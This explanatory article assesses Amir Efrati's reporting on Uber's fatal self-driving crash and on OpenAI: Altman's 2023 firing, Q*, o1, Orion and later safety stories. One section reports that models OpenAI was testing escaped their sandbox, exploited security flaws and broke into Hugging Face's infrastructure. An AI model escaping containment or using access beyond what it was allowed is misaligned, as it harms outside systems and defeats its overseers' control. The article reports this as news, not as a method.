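# Amir Efrati's Reporting on OpenAI and Other AI Labs

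## Who is Amir Efrati, and how does he get his stories?

Amir Efrati is an American journalist and co-executive editor of The Information, a subscription news site in San Francisco that covers technology and business. He has written or co-written many of its stories on OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, including several from the days in November 2023 when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of these stories rely on unnamed sources, so they were hard for readers to check when they appeared. Readers can now check a fair number of them against evidence that came out later.

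Efrati comes from Iowa and graduated from its state university. He spent nine years at *The Wall Street Journal*, covering technology, health and criminal justice. According to his author page at The Information, he was the first to report the arrest of Bernard Madoff, the financier who ran one of the largest frauds in history, and federal judges have cited his articles on criminal sentencing. He then helped launch The Information in 2013. He was its executive editor by July 2022, according to a staff note reprinted in *Mandaro named ME at The Information* (Roush, 2022).

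Most of Efrati's awards are for his reporting on Uber and self-driving vehicles. That work won Best in Business awards from the Society for Advancing Business Editing and Writing, a professional body for American business journalists, every year from 2017 to 2020. His OpenAI coverage was part of a package that won in 2023, so he shares that award with colleagues.

Efrati is a reporter, and he seldom argues a position on AI risk. His coverage of the dangers of advanced AI mostly reports what people inside the companies told him or his colleagues. The opinions he posts on The Information's reader forum are about markets and deals, and he usually phrases them as questions, such as whether Adobe's $20 billion price for the design company Figma was wise, or whether revenue from AI justifies what companies spend on it.

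### How The Information works

Jessica Lessin, also a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter, started the site with no advertising. A subscription cost $39 a month or $399 a year. Digiday's *Why a new tech news site spurns ads for subscriptions* called that a tough sell when so much technology news was free. The site has since added newsletters, company organization charts, databases and a daily streaming show called TITV, and it now sells "brand partnerships" to companies that want to reach its readers. It still markets itself to subscribers mainly on its exclusive reporting.

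Because the site charges about $400 a year, it has to publish information its readers cannot get elsewhere, which in this field usually means news a company has not announced. Columbia Journalism Review described a newsroom that encourages fewer, deeper stories over frequent thin ones. It also reported complaints that Lessin, the founder, was too close to the people she was supposed to be covering. Efrati's record on Uber does not fit that criticism well, but access is a reasonable concern in any newsroom that depends on insiders.

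The paywall has another effect. Most people learn of a scoop from free outlets that summarize it, and the summaries can change it.

Efrati's stories rely on internal documents and on anonymous sources, whose identities he knows but does not publish. How much a reader can check varies widely between stories. For example, the opening of his long article on how Uber spent about $2.5 billion on self-driving cars is based on a 1,500-word email in which a manager told Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, that the car struggled with simple routes. The Information had seen the email and confirmed who wrote it, but withheld the name. Readers have to trust the site that the email exists and is quoted fairly. It is still stronger evidence than a source's memory of a meeting, because the manager wrote it before any reporter asked about it.

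Shared bylines make it harder to tell what Efrati himself contributed. Of the five articles The Information lists for him from November 2023, only *OpenAI Leaders Split on AI 'Safety' Before Ousting Altman* carries his name alone. He wrote *Before OpenAI Ousted Altman, Employees Disagreed Over AI 'Safety'* with Jon Victor, Stephanie Palazzolo and Anissa Gardizy. He shared a story on the interim chief executive's message about Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, with Erin Woo, Gardizy and Aaron Holmes, and two stories on resignations with Victor. A byline does not show who found the source, wrote the text or edited it, and as an editor Efrati may also have shaped stories that do not carry his name. A recent Information story on the share-offering documents of Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, has six bylines, none of them his.

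Efrati and two colleagues announced three hires in a note to staff that Talking Biz News published in October 2024. One was Kevin McLaughlin, who was returning to cover business technology, AI and cloud computing. They credited McLaughlin and another reporter with a central part in the site's early coverage of OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft. They also mentioned an internal group called the "AI Huddle", with which McLaughlin had shared his expectations about the chipmaker Nvidia and its largest customers. The note suggests that Efrati, as an editor, helped recruit and organize the people who cover AI, and that the coverage was a group effort from early on.

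He also appears on television and radio. His author page lists CNBC, PBS, the BBC, Fox and NPR.

### OpenAI's board in 2023

The November 2023 stories are hard to follow without knowing who could fire whom at OpenAI. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors, whose returns it capped. The nonprofit's board kept authority over the subsidiary, an arrangement known as nonprofit control. The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner did not. Microsoft had committed billions of dollars but had no seat.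 A majority of the directors could dismiss the chief executive without the consent of investors or employees.

### The Uber crash story and the official findings

Efrati's Uber coverage is a better place to start checking his work than his OpenAI coverage, because he wrote the main stories alone and federal investigators later examined the same events with access to the car's data.

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee was behind the wheel to supervise the system. On May 7 Efrati published a story in The Information headlined *Uber Finds Deadly Accident Likely Caused By Software Set to Ignore Objects On Road*. According to Highways Magazine, he attributed the account to two people briefed about the crash.

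The car's sensors had detected Herzberg, these people said, but the software had not reacted right away because of how Uber had tuned it. Any self-driving system has to ignore some of what its sensors detect, such as a plastic bag blowing across the road, to avoid needless alarms, or false positives. If it ignores too little, the car brakes constantly for nothing, and if it ignores too much, it will eventually fail to brake for something real. Uber executives believed they had tuned theirs to ignore too much. Ars Technica's *Software bug led to death in Uber’s self-driving crash* (2018) quoted Efrati's explanation that Uber wanted a comfortable ride and was racing to let customers in the Phoenix area travel with nobody behind the wheel by the end of the year. Phoenix New Times' *Uber Autonomous Car Detected Pedestrian Before Fatal Impact but Didn’t Stop* quoted the story as saying that the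 perception software, which combines the sensor data and labels the objects around the car, was "likely working properly".

*Phoenix New Times* asked Uber whether anything in the article was false, and the company disputed nothing. This is weak evidence that the article was accurate, because Uber had good reason to keep quiet either way. It said it could not discuss the crash while it was cooperating with federal investigators. The same investigators had recently removed Tesla from the inquiry into another fatal crash after Tesla made public statements about the cause (Meyer, 2018, *Uber Reportedly Knows Why Its Self-Driving Tech Didn’t Prevent the Deadly Arizona*).

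Other outlets also changed the story when they repeated it. Both Meyer and CNET's *Uber's fatal self-driving crash reportedly caused by software* (2018) wrote that Uber executives had spoken to The Information. In the passage that *Highways Magazine* quoted, Efrati wrote only that executives held a certain belief, and his sources were two people who had been briefed. He did not say whether the two were executives.

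The official account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, is the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents. It adopted this final report in November 2019, eighteen months after Efrati's story. Its investigators reconstructed the last seconds from the car's recorded data:

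| Seconds before impact | What the system classified Herzberg as | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternately unknown object and vehicle | Alternately stationary and moving along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane | None |
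| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Braking held back for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Audible alert and gradual slowing |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian, and its changing labels also disrupted its prediction of her movement. The software predicted where an object would go from its earlier positions and a typical goal for that kind of object, such as a vehicle continuing in its lane. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and started again. Unknown objects had no goal and were treated as stationary. Pedestrians had no goal either unless they were near a crosswalk. The software could still work out a crossing path from a pedestrian's speed, but only if the classification stayed steady. It therefore treated her as a series of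 new objects, most of them stationary, even though she was walking steadily across the road.

When avoiding a collision would take very hard braking, above about 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, Uber's design held the brakes back for one second while the system rechecked the hazard or the human took over. The human got no alert when that second began. If the car could still avoid a crash afterwards, it would brake as hard as Uber's limits allowed. Otherwise, it would only sound an alert and slow gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. Uber told the investigators that it had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms could cause extreme maneuvers for no reason.

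Much of the scoop held up. The sensors detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash, and the car failed to react promptly, partly because of a design choice Uber had made for fear of false alarms. Efrati got this from two people within two months of the crash, while the investigation was still open and Uber was saying nothing of substance in public.

The claim about perception is the weak point. The software gave one person a series of different labels, all wrong, so it was not working properly in any useful sense. Efrati had hedged with "likely", but the hedge does not save his explanation that the car recognized what was ahead and ignored it because of a badly set threshold. For most of those five seconds, the system did not predict that Herzberg would enter the car's path, so there was nothing to suppress. The NTSB also faulted Uber for not preparing for people who cross away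 from crosswalks. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators had encountered such people.

The one-second delay may have mattered less than it seems. At 1.2 seconds before impact the car was doing 43 mph, and Uber's limits let the braking build up only gradually. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that braking at once within those limits would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. Earlier recognition would have made a far bigger difference. Uber later rewrote the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to allow for jaywalkers. Beene and Levin (2019) report in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018 Wasn’t Programmed to* that Uber told investigators the new version would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact.

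The headline's word "caused" also needs qualifying, though Efrati was reporting Uber's own early conclusion. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Efrati also reported, in a briefing, that she had been watching Hulu, a video streaming service. The board said that Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, which it traced to an inadequate safety culture, contributed to the crash. It also listed Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's thin oversight of testing as contributing factors. Uber had also switched off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during tests to avoid possible radar interference, which removed a safeguard that might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

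The public record doesn't explain why well-placed people were wrong about the perception software. Uber's engineers may not have finished their own analysis by early May. Briefings also leave out detail, and "we tuned it too far" is easier to pass on than a fault in how the software kept track of objects. The tuning explanation is less embarrassing too, since a company can adjust a threshold more easily than it can explain a car that cannot recognize a woman with a bicycle. Two sources who had heard the same briefing could agree and both be wrong.

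### His other self-driving coverage

Seven months later Efrati published a story with firmer support. On March 13, 2018, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, had sent an 890-word email to the head of the self-driving unit, Eric Meyhofer, and six other executives and lawyers. Miller warned that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage" and that some backup drivers were badly trained or kept their jobs after repeated mistakes. He left the company that month. SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) quotes his statement that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February. The Information named Miller and printed the whole email, so readers could check the article against it. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett,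 2018) reports that The Information also checked his claims with current and former employees.

Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reported that Miller had proposed putting a second person back in each car. Uber had cut its crews from two to one less than five months before Herzberg's death. The NTSB's later findings closely support Miller's warning on staffing and supervision. It concluded that the cut gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a safeguard, and that Uber rarely used the means it had to review its operators' behavior.

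Efrati also covered Uber's competitors. In March 2018 he reported that the test cars of Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, often swerved and hesitated, and sometimes stopped for roadside bushes. After the Uber story, Ars Technica pointed out that such timid driving might show proper caution in a car still being tested. Efrati's author page also credits him with reporting on the dangers and limits of self-driving development at Tesla and at Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project. He was the sole author of an interview with Anthony Levandowski, the former Google engineer who pleaded guilty to having stolen a trade secret before he joined Uber. The interview, which The Information billed as Levandowski's first since his presidential pardon, was about his startup's move into mining.

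## What did his reporting show about Altman's firing and safety disputes at OpenAI?

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board removed Altman and said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the directors, but gave no examples. At 7:13 that evening, San Francisco time, The Information posted a short item in which Efrati reported that OpenAI's leaders had split over AI safety, and that the divisions "could explain why Altman departed abruptly". He and his colleagues developed this explanation in two longer stories. A law firm's review and sworn testimony have since provided much more evidence about the firing, which supports the facts in those stories better than it supports the explanation.

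### The stories from the weekend of the firing

Efrati wrote the more important of the two, *Before OpenAI Ousted Altman, Employees Disagreed Over AI 'Safety'*, for The Information with Victor, Palazzolo and Gardizy. Its best evidence is a transcript of a staff meeting that OpenAI called after the news broke. Sutskever, a board member whose job included limiting the harm that OpenAI's AI might do to society, took the questions. At least two employees asked him whether the firing was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover".

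The transcript is good evidence of what people said in that meeting but much weaker evidence of why the board acted, and the four reporters didn't quite claim otherwise. In the story's free opening, they suggested a motive indirectly. They wrote that the firing "followed" internal arguments about whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough, according to people with knowledge of the situation. Those arguments were on some employees' minds at the meeting, and some took the question about a coup to imply that Sutskever may have thought Altman was commercializing the software too quickly, at the expense of safety.

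All of that may well be true, but the last step is a guess by unnamed employees about what a director was thinking, prompted by a question from other employees. Someone who saw only the headline would have learned of a safety dispute and then a firing, and would naturally have assumed that the dispute led to the firing.

In *Three Senior OpenAI Researchers Resign as Crisis Deepens*, also in The Information, Efrati and Victor reported that three people had told associates on Friday night that they were leaving: Jakub Pachocki, the director of research; Aleksander Madry, who led a team evaluating potential risks from AI; and Szymon Sidor, a researcher there for seven years. This was a firm claim to base on anonymous sources, since any of the three could have contradicted it the next morning.

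The two reporters also wrote that the resignations underscored "long-simmering divisions" over safety practices, but if anything, the resignations suggest the opposite. The reporters described them as a sign of immense disappointment that the board had fired Altman. If the firing had been a simple contest between people worried about risk and people eager to sell products, the head of the risk team should have been pleased. Loyalty to Altman, or anger at how the board had behaved, explains his resignation better.

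The Information published a competing explanation on Saturday morning. According to an internal OpenAI memo, the cause was a "breakdown in communication", not "malfeasance". By Monday employees were threatening to quit unless the directors resigned, and Sutskever had signed their letter. OpenAI agreed to rehire Altman the next day. Of the two explanations the site published that weekend, the memo's was closer to what OpenAI's lawyers later concluded.

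### What the later evidence shows

The most direct contradiction of the safety explanation came in March 2024, when OpenAI released a summary of an investigation into the firing. A special committee of its new board had hired the law firm WilmerHale the previous December, and the firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary, the firing "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or from concerns about the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors, customers and partners. The old board had lost trust in Altman. This rules out, almost word for word, the motive that some employees had read into the question about a coup. It also counts against a disputed report that staff had alarmed the board with a letter about a research project called Q*.

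WilmerHale's review cleared Altman only in part. The firm found that the directors had the authority to fire him and that their public statement gave their reasons accurately, which means it accepted that they had fired him over concerns about his candor. It also found that they had rushed the decision without notifying the main stakeholders or letting Altman answer their concerns, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

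This account calls for caution because OpenAI published only a summary and kept the investigation report private, as OODA Loop (2024) noted, so outsiders cannot see what the witnesses told the lawyers or which questions the lawyers left out. The committee was also part of the board that declared its full confidence in Altman and returned him to his seat on the same day. The public accounts of the findings also differ slightly. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024) quotes the board's chair, Bret Taylor, describing a loss of trust in both Altman and Brockman, while the written summary mentions only Altman.

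The phrase "product safety" is also fairly narrow. It clearly covers whether ChatGPT was fit to release, but it may not cover a director's doubts about whether Altman should be in charge of far more powerful systems in ten years.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to fire Altman, has given much the same account since 2024. When OpenAI released the summary, she and Tasha McCauley said in a joint statement that they had told the investigators "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable" (Techlife News, *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation*, 2024). Two years later, Toner testified by video in a lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk had brought against the company and Altman. Fortune (2026) reported her saying that the cause was a "pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and candor and his resistance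 to board oversight, rather than any single thing.

Toner has an obvious interest in defending a decision that cost her her board seat, but that gives her little reason to hide a safety motive. Given the nonprofit's mission, firing a chief executive for being reckless would have been easier to defend in public than firing him for being evasive.

Sutskever's testimony is the most useful because the employees were guessing at his motive. *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a record of his sworn testimony in the Musk case on October 1, 2025, confirms that he had written a memo about Altman and included screenshots. He gave more detail at the trial the following May, where, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he said he had spent about a year collecting evidence that Altman had shown a "consistent pattern of lying". At the board's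 request, he compiled the evidence into a 52-page document. He had also talked with Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, "for a long time" about removing Altman. Fortune's account of the memo is mostly about the claim that Altman managed badly, setting executives against one another and damaging trust and productivity at the company.

Sutskever also confirmed that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before the vote, so he had the idea by November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. The billion-dollar business in Efrati's story hardly existed then. OpenAI was already selling access to its models, so Sutskever could have had some worry about its commercial work, but the rush to market that employees had in mind in 2023 can't be what first turned him against Altman.

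The best evidence for a safety motive comes from the same witness. Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown* reported that he described Altman's conduct as "not conducive to safe AGI". This remark supports the view that concerns about candor and safety cannot be separated at a company like OpenAI. A part-time board cannot inspect a model itself, so it relies on the chief executive to tell it what the company has built, how staff have tested it and when they plan to release it. If he misleads the directors, they cannot do the job the nonprofit structure gave them, whether or not any particular product is dangerous.

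Another detail from the deposition favors this view. Rocket Drew reported in The Information that Anthropic and OpenAI had discussed a merger in the days after the firing, which could have put Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in charge of both companies. Amodei had left OpenAI in 2020 after disagreements over how to run an AI company given the risks. A board that cared nothing about safety would probably not have considered him, although OpenAI's board also needed a chief executive and may not have had many options.

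Safety was a good part of why candor mattered so much to these directors.

There is less support for the November 2023 stories. They suggested that Altman was moving too fast to sell the technology, but neither Toner nor Sutskever gave that as the reason for the firing in the testimony that Fortune and Reuters reported. Sutskever's reasons alone don't explain the board's decision, because without Altman's and Brockman's votes, a majority needed all four of the other directors. Sutskever later said he regretted his part in the firing. Musk lost the case in May 2026, as Drew reported in The Information, but the court was deciding Musk's claims against OpenAI, so the result is little evidence of why the directors voted as they did.

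### Departures and nonprofit control

In August 2024 Efrati, Palazzolo and Victor reported in The Information that Brockman was taking an extended leave from OpenAI, and that the product leader Peter Deng and another co-founder, John Schulman, were leaving the company. Schulman moved to Anthropic to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He wrote publicly that his move, which looks like another safety dispute, was not due to a lack of support for such research at OpenAI.

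The reporters were right to describe Brockman's absence as a leave rather than a departure. He came back, and in August 2026 he told the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, that her time at the company was ending, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity*.

Other reporters at The Information also covered OpenAI's safety staff. In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers for allegedly leaking information. One was Leopold Aschenbrenner, an ally of Sutskever who worked on AI safety. The other, Pavel Izmailov, worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. Woo and Palazzolo also wrote that the board's investigation had "exonerated" Altman, which goes further than OpenAI's own summary. The summary said only that his conduct did not require the board to fire him, and the board may still have had good reason to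 do so.

OpenAI's leadership has kept changing since then. Palazzolo and Efrati reported in The Information in March 2026 that Altman had given up direct oversight of some company functions. *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July during a larger leadership shakeup.

OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's control of its business, which had let the directors fire Altman, but it dropped the plan in May 2025. Efrati, Palazzolo and Natasha Mascarenhas analyzed the decision in *What OpenAI's Governance Reversal Means*. A news item on Efrati's author page at The Information called the decision a "partial victory" for Musk, who had been fighting the plan in court.

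OpenAI completed a revised restructuring in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholder returns. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. Microsoft holds roughly 27% of the company, a stake worth about $135 billion, according to Ehsan (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*.

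"Partial victory" was a fair description because the nonprofit kept control on paper, even though Musk later lost at trial. It is harder to say how much power that control gives the board in practice. In November 2023 the directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they agreed to take him back within five days. Investors were pressing for his return, most of the staff were threatening to leave, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered them jobs. The 2025 restructuring did not remove any of those pressures.

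### The Hugging Face intrusion

Efrati's 2026 safety reporting starts from an undisputed breach at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them away from outside systems, and had then broken into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

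Two days later, Efrati, Aaron Holmes and Rocket Drew published *Why OpenAI's Hugging Face AI Hack Spooked Employees* in The Information. Multiple people at OpenAI told them that the episode had "shocked and unsettled" the company. The article challenged a cynical reading of the disclosure as a boast about how dangerous OpenAI's technology had become. Some commentators had pointed out that the AI had only done as it was told, since OpenAI was testing its ability to hack.

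Employees saying they were alarmed is weak evidence against a charge of marketing, since a company that wanted to look frighteningly capable would be happy for its staff to sound frightened. The order of events is more persuasive. Hugging Face, the victim, had announced the intrusion the week before OpenAI explained it, and had blamed an autonomous AI system without knowing which model was behind it.

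OpenAI's own technical report, published in August, supports the view that the company had lost track of what its models were doing, and makes the shock harder to excuse. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and getting out of their test environments. The employees who spoke to Efrati and his colleagues may not have known about those signs two days after the disclosure.

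A later story suggests that OpenAI's leaders shared the worry. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, from November 2026, reports that staff scrambled over the summer to understand how their AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Altman and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, a startup that tries to work out why AI models behave as they do.

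### Rivals working together

On July 28, Palazzolo and Efrati wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington*, a column for The Information, that the two companies were lobbying for the same changes to a federal framework for evaluating the most advanced models. The Trump administration was due to finish the framework by August 1. Both companies wanted government reviews to cover competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI, and both were warning about Chinese open-source models. Some competitors replied that the government should focus on OpenAI and Anthropic because their models were the most capable and so potentially the most dangerous.

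The column is more opinionated than Efrati's news stories. He and Palazzolo called the arrangement an "unholy alliance" and attributed it to self-preservation. That is plausible, because a review that slows only the two leaders helps everyone behind them. But a company that sincerely thought any sufficiently capable model needed checking could lobby the same way, and the positions the column describes don't show which motive was stronger.

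It's also hard to tell whether the lobbying worked. The White House decided not to publish the framework, and only a few participating companies have seen it, according to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work*. The evidence that the companies were talking to each other is better. In September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

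That month The Information also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models for flaws and dangers. The two companies had already evaluated each other's public models in the summer of 2025 and published the results, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025).

The 2026 story changed as other outlets repeated it. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial site, ran a summary under the headline *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, which means that the companies "are in talks", though the text places the discussions earlier in the year. Ehsan, working from a podcast's summary, wrote that the companies had abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons", but then argued at length that they must have done so because testing would reveal a model's weaknesses to a rival and create a written record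 of known dangers for plaintiffs to use. The worry about lawsuits is reasonable, but the worry about secrets fits the reported terms less well, because each company would have had access only to models the other was already selling, and both promised not to keep the other's data.

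## What did his reporting show about how fast AI was improving?

The day after OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, Efrati and Victor published the first of several stories about how quickly the company's models were getting better. The stories cover two ways of improving a language model.

The older way is more pretraining. In this stage, the first and largest part of training, a model learns to predict the next word or fragment of a word in a very large collection of text. Researchers track its progress by its loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next. Better predictions mean lower loss. Loss falls steadily as a company adds computing power, but Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and his colleagues found in 2020 that cutting it by about 11% takes roughly ten times the computing power.

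The newer way is to build a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. Developers usually train these models by reinforcement learning. The model tries many problems whose answers a computer can check, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of steps that led to right answers. The model then does better when it gets more computing time per question. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss does not depend on this later stage. A company can therefore make little progress in pretraining and still release much better models.

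### Q* and the disputed letter

On November 22, 2023, Victor and Efrati published *OpenAI Made an AI Breakthrough Before Altman Firing, Stoking Excitement and Concern*. They reported that Sutskever had led a technical advance, and that Pachocki and Sidor had used it to build a model called Q* (pronounced "Q star"), which could solve math problems it had not seen before. Staff had been passing around a demonstration, and some worried that OpenAI lacked proper safeguards for such a model.

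"Not seen before" matters because a language model may have met a textbook problem during pretraining and reproduce the answer. The problems were at grade-school level, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"*, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI board’s ouster of Sam Altman followed potential AGI breakthrough* (2023) noted that systems already on the market could solve them. In May 2023 OpenAI had published a method that solved 78% of a sample of much harder competition problems. The excitement was presumably about how Q* worked and how far the method might go. The Decoder also cited The Information's report that in 2021 Sutskever had started a project called GPT-Zero, which would give a language model more time and computing power to produce an answer. This fairly describes the reasoning models that OpenAI began selling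 three years later.

The same day, Reuters published a more dramatic claim in *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023). Two people told Reuters that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. The Information's story was about the model and did not report the letter. A source told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the firing. Pixel Envy's *About That OpenAI 'Breakthrough'* noted that Reuters had two sources and The Verge had one, but that Reuters had not seen the letter. Both accounts of the letter could be true if researchers wrote one that never reached the directors. The law firm later found that the firing did not arise from the pace of development, which supports The Verge's source on the most important point, whether research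 progress played a part in the firing.

Victor and Efrati were more careful than Reuters, but their headline had the same weakness as Efrati's story from the weekend of the firing. It put a breakthrough just before a dismissal and left readers to connect them. Marketing AI Institute, for one, thought it possible that Q* had scared people at OpenAI and led to Altman's removal. But Pachocki and Sidor, the reported builders of Q*, appeared to side with Altman. Both resigned when the board fired him and came back when he did.

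OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied the story. The company said Murati had told employees what the press was reporting but had not commented on its accuracy. A week later Altman told The Verge that he had no particular comment on "that unfortunate leak", which is hard to read as a denial. Stephanie Palazzolo, writing in The Information the following week, called Q* "a big deal, for sure". She also cited Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of AI companies, who mocked the alarm by pointing out that Microsoft's OpenAI-powered search engine had just claimed that Australia did not exist.

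### From Strawberry to o1

Efrati wrote about Q* again in August 2024, with Woo and Palazzolo. Their story in The Information, *OpenAI Races to Launch 'Strawberry' Reasoning AI to Boost Chatbot Business*, cited two people who had been involved in the effort. It said that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry and hoped to launch it in a chatbot, possibly ChatGPT, as soon as that fall. According to the story, Strawberry could solve unfamiliar math problems and had also been trained on programming problems, but it wasn't limited to technical questions. The Information also reported that week that OpenAI was using Strawberry to produce training data for an upcoming model called Orion.

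OpenAI released o1 in ChatGPT on September 12. Noam Brown, one of the researchers behind it, announced it with a strawberry emoji. The company said o1 scored 83% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, against 13% for GPT-4o, its main model at the time. The 83% came from taking the most common answer out of 64 attempts, but o1 scored 74% with one attempt. It also did better the longer it worked on a problem.

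The August story got the product, its abilities and its timing right a couple of weeks ahead. The release also makes the 2023 story look much better than it did when Marcus joked about it, because a model that could reason through unfamiliar math turned out to be the start of something large.

OpenAI's announcement of o1 did not mention Q*, so the link between the two still depends on anonymous sources. The model's release also isn't evidence that the letter to the board existed, and the benchmark scores don't show how many employees were worried in 2023 or whether they had good reason. OpenAI's safety assessment does give those worries a little support. The company rated o1 a "medium" risk for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which was higher than its rating for earlier models but still low enough to release.

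### Orion and the slowdown

Two months after OpenAI released o1, Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati published *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows* in The Information. It is probably the most widely discussed of Efrati's stories on AI progress. They reported that Orion was better than OpenAI's existing models, but that the improvement was much smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Orion did better at language tasks but might not reliably beat its predecessor at others, such as coding. One reason for the smaller gain was a shortage of fresh, high-quality text to train on, and OpenAI had set up a team to work out how to keep improving its models despite the shortage. They also reported that Google was making changes after similar difficulties.

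The free opening of the story says only that the rate of improvement in the "basic building blocks" of AI products, meaning large language models, "appears to be slowing down", and that OpenAI was developing new techniques to make up for it. Many people took this to mean that AI had hit a wall. Altman replied on X a few days later that "there is no wall". Other OpenAI staff argued that bigger pretraining runs still helped, and that spending more computing time on each question had given them a second way to improve models.

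These replies dispute the broad reading but barely address the narrow one. Finding a second way to make progress isn't evidence that the first was still working well. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI by then, told Reuters that month that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He had a new company to promote, which he said was trying something different, but he had also done as much as anyone to persuade the field that scale worked.

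Orion came out in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, which Altman said would be the company's last model without built-in reasoning. OpenAI's published results fit the story fairly well:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 (Orion) | o3-mini, a reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition math (AIME 2024) | 9% | 37% | 87% |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 31% | 38% | 61% |

GPT-4.5 did beat GPT-4o at coding, so the suggestion that it might not was too pessimistic, at least for the finished model. But the gain was small, and a much cheaper reasoning model did far better. OpenAI had also decided not to call the model GPT-5.

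The same three reporters returned to the subject in August 2025, days before the release of GPT-5, with *Inside OpenAI's Rocky Path to GPT-5*, a story in The Information that was also about reasoning models. In December 2024 OpenAI had published striking test results for a new reasoning model, o3. But when researchers turned it into a version that could chat with customers, the gains "largely vanished", according to two people involved in developing it.

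Outside tests support a weaker version of this claim, that the o3 OpenAI released in April 2025 scored much lower than the December figures. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, had measured the December version at 76%, and at 88% with a huge amount of computing. The released version got 53% at its medium setting. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, OpenAI had claimed more than 25%, while Epoch AI, the research group that built the benchmark, measured the released model at about 10%. Some of the difference comes from how much computing time each version got, so the results don't isolate the effect of turning o3 into a chatbot.

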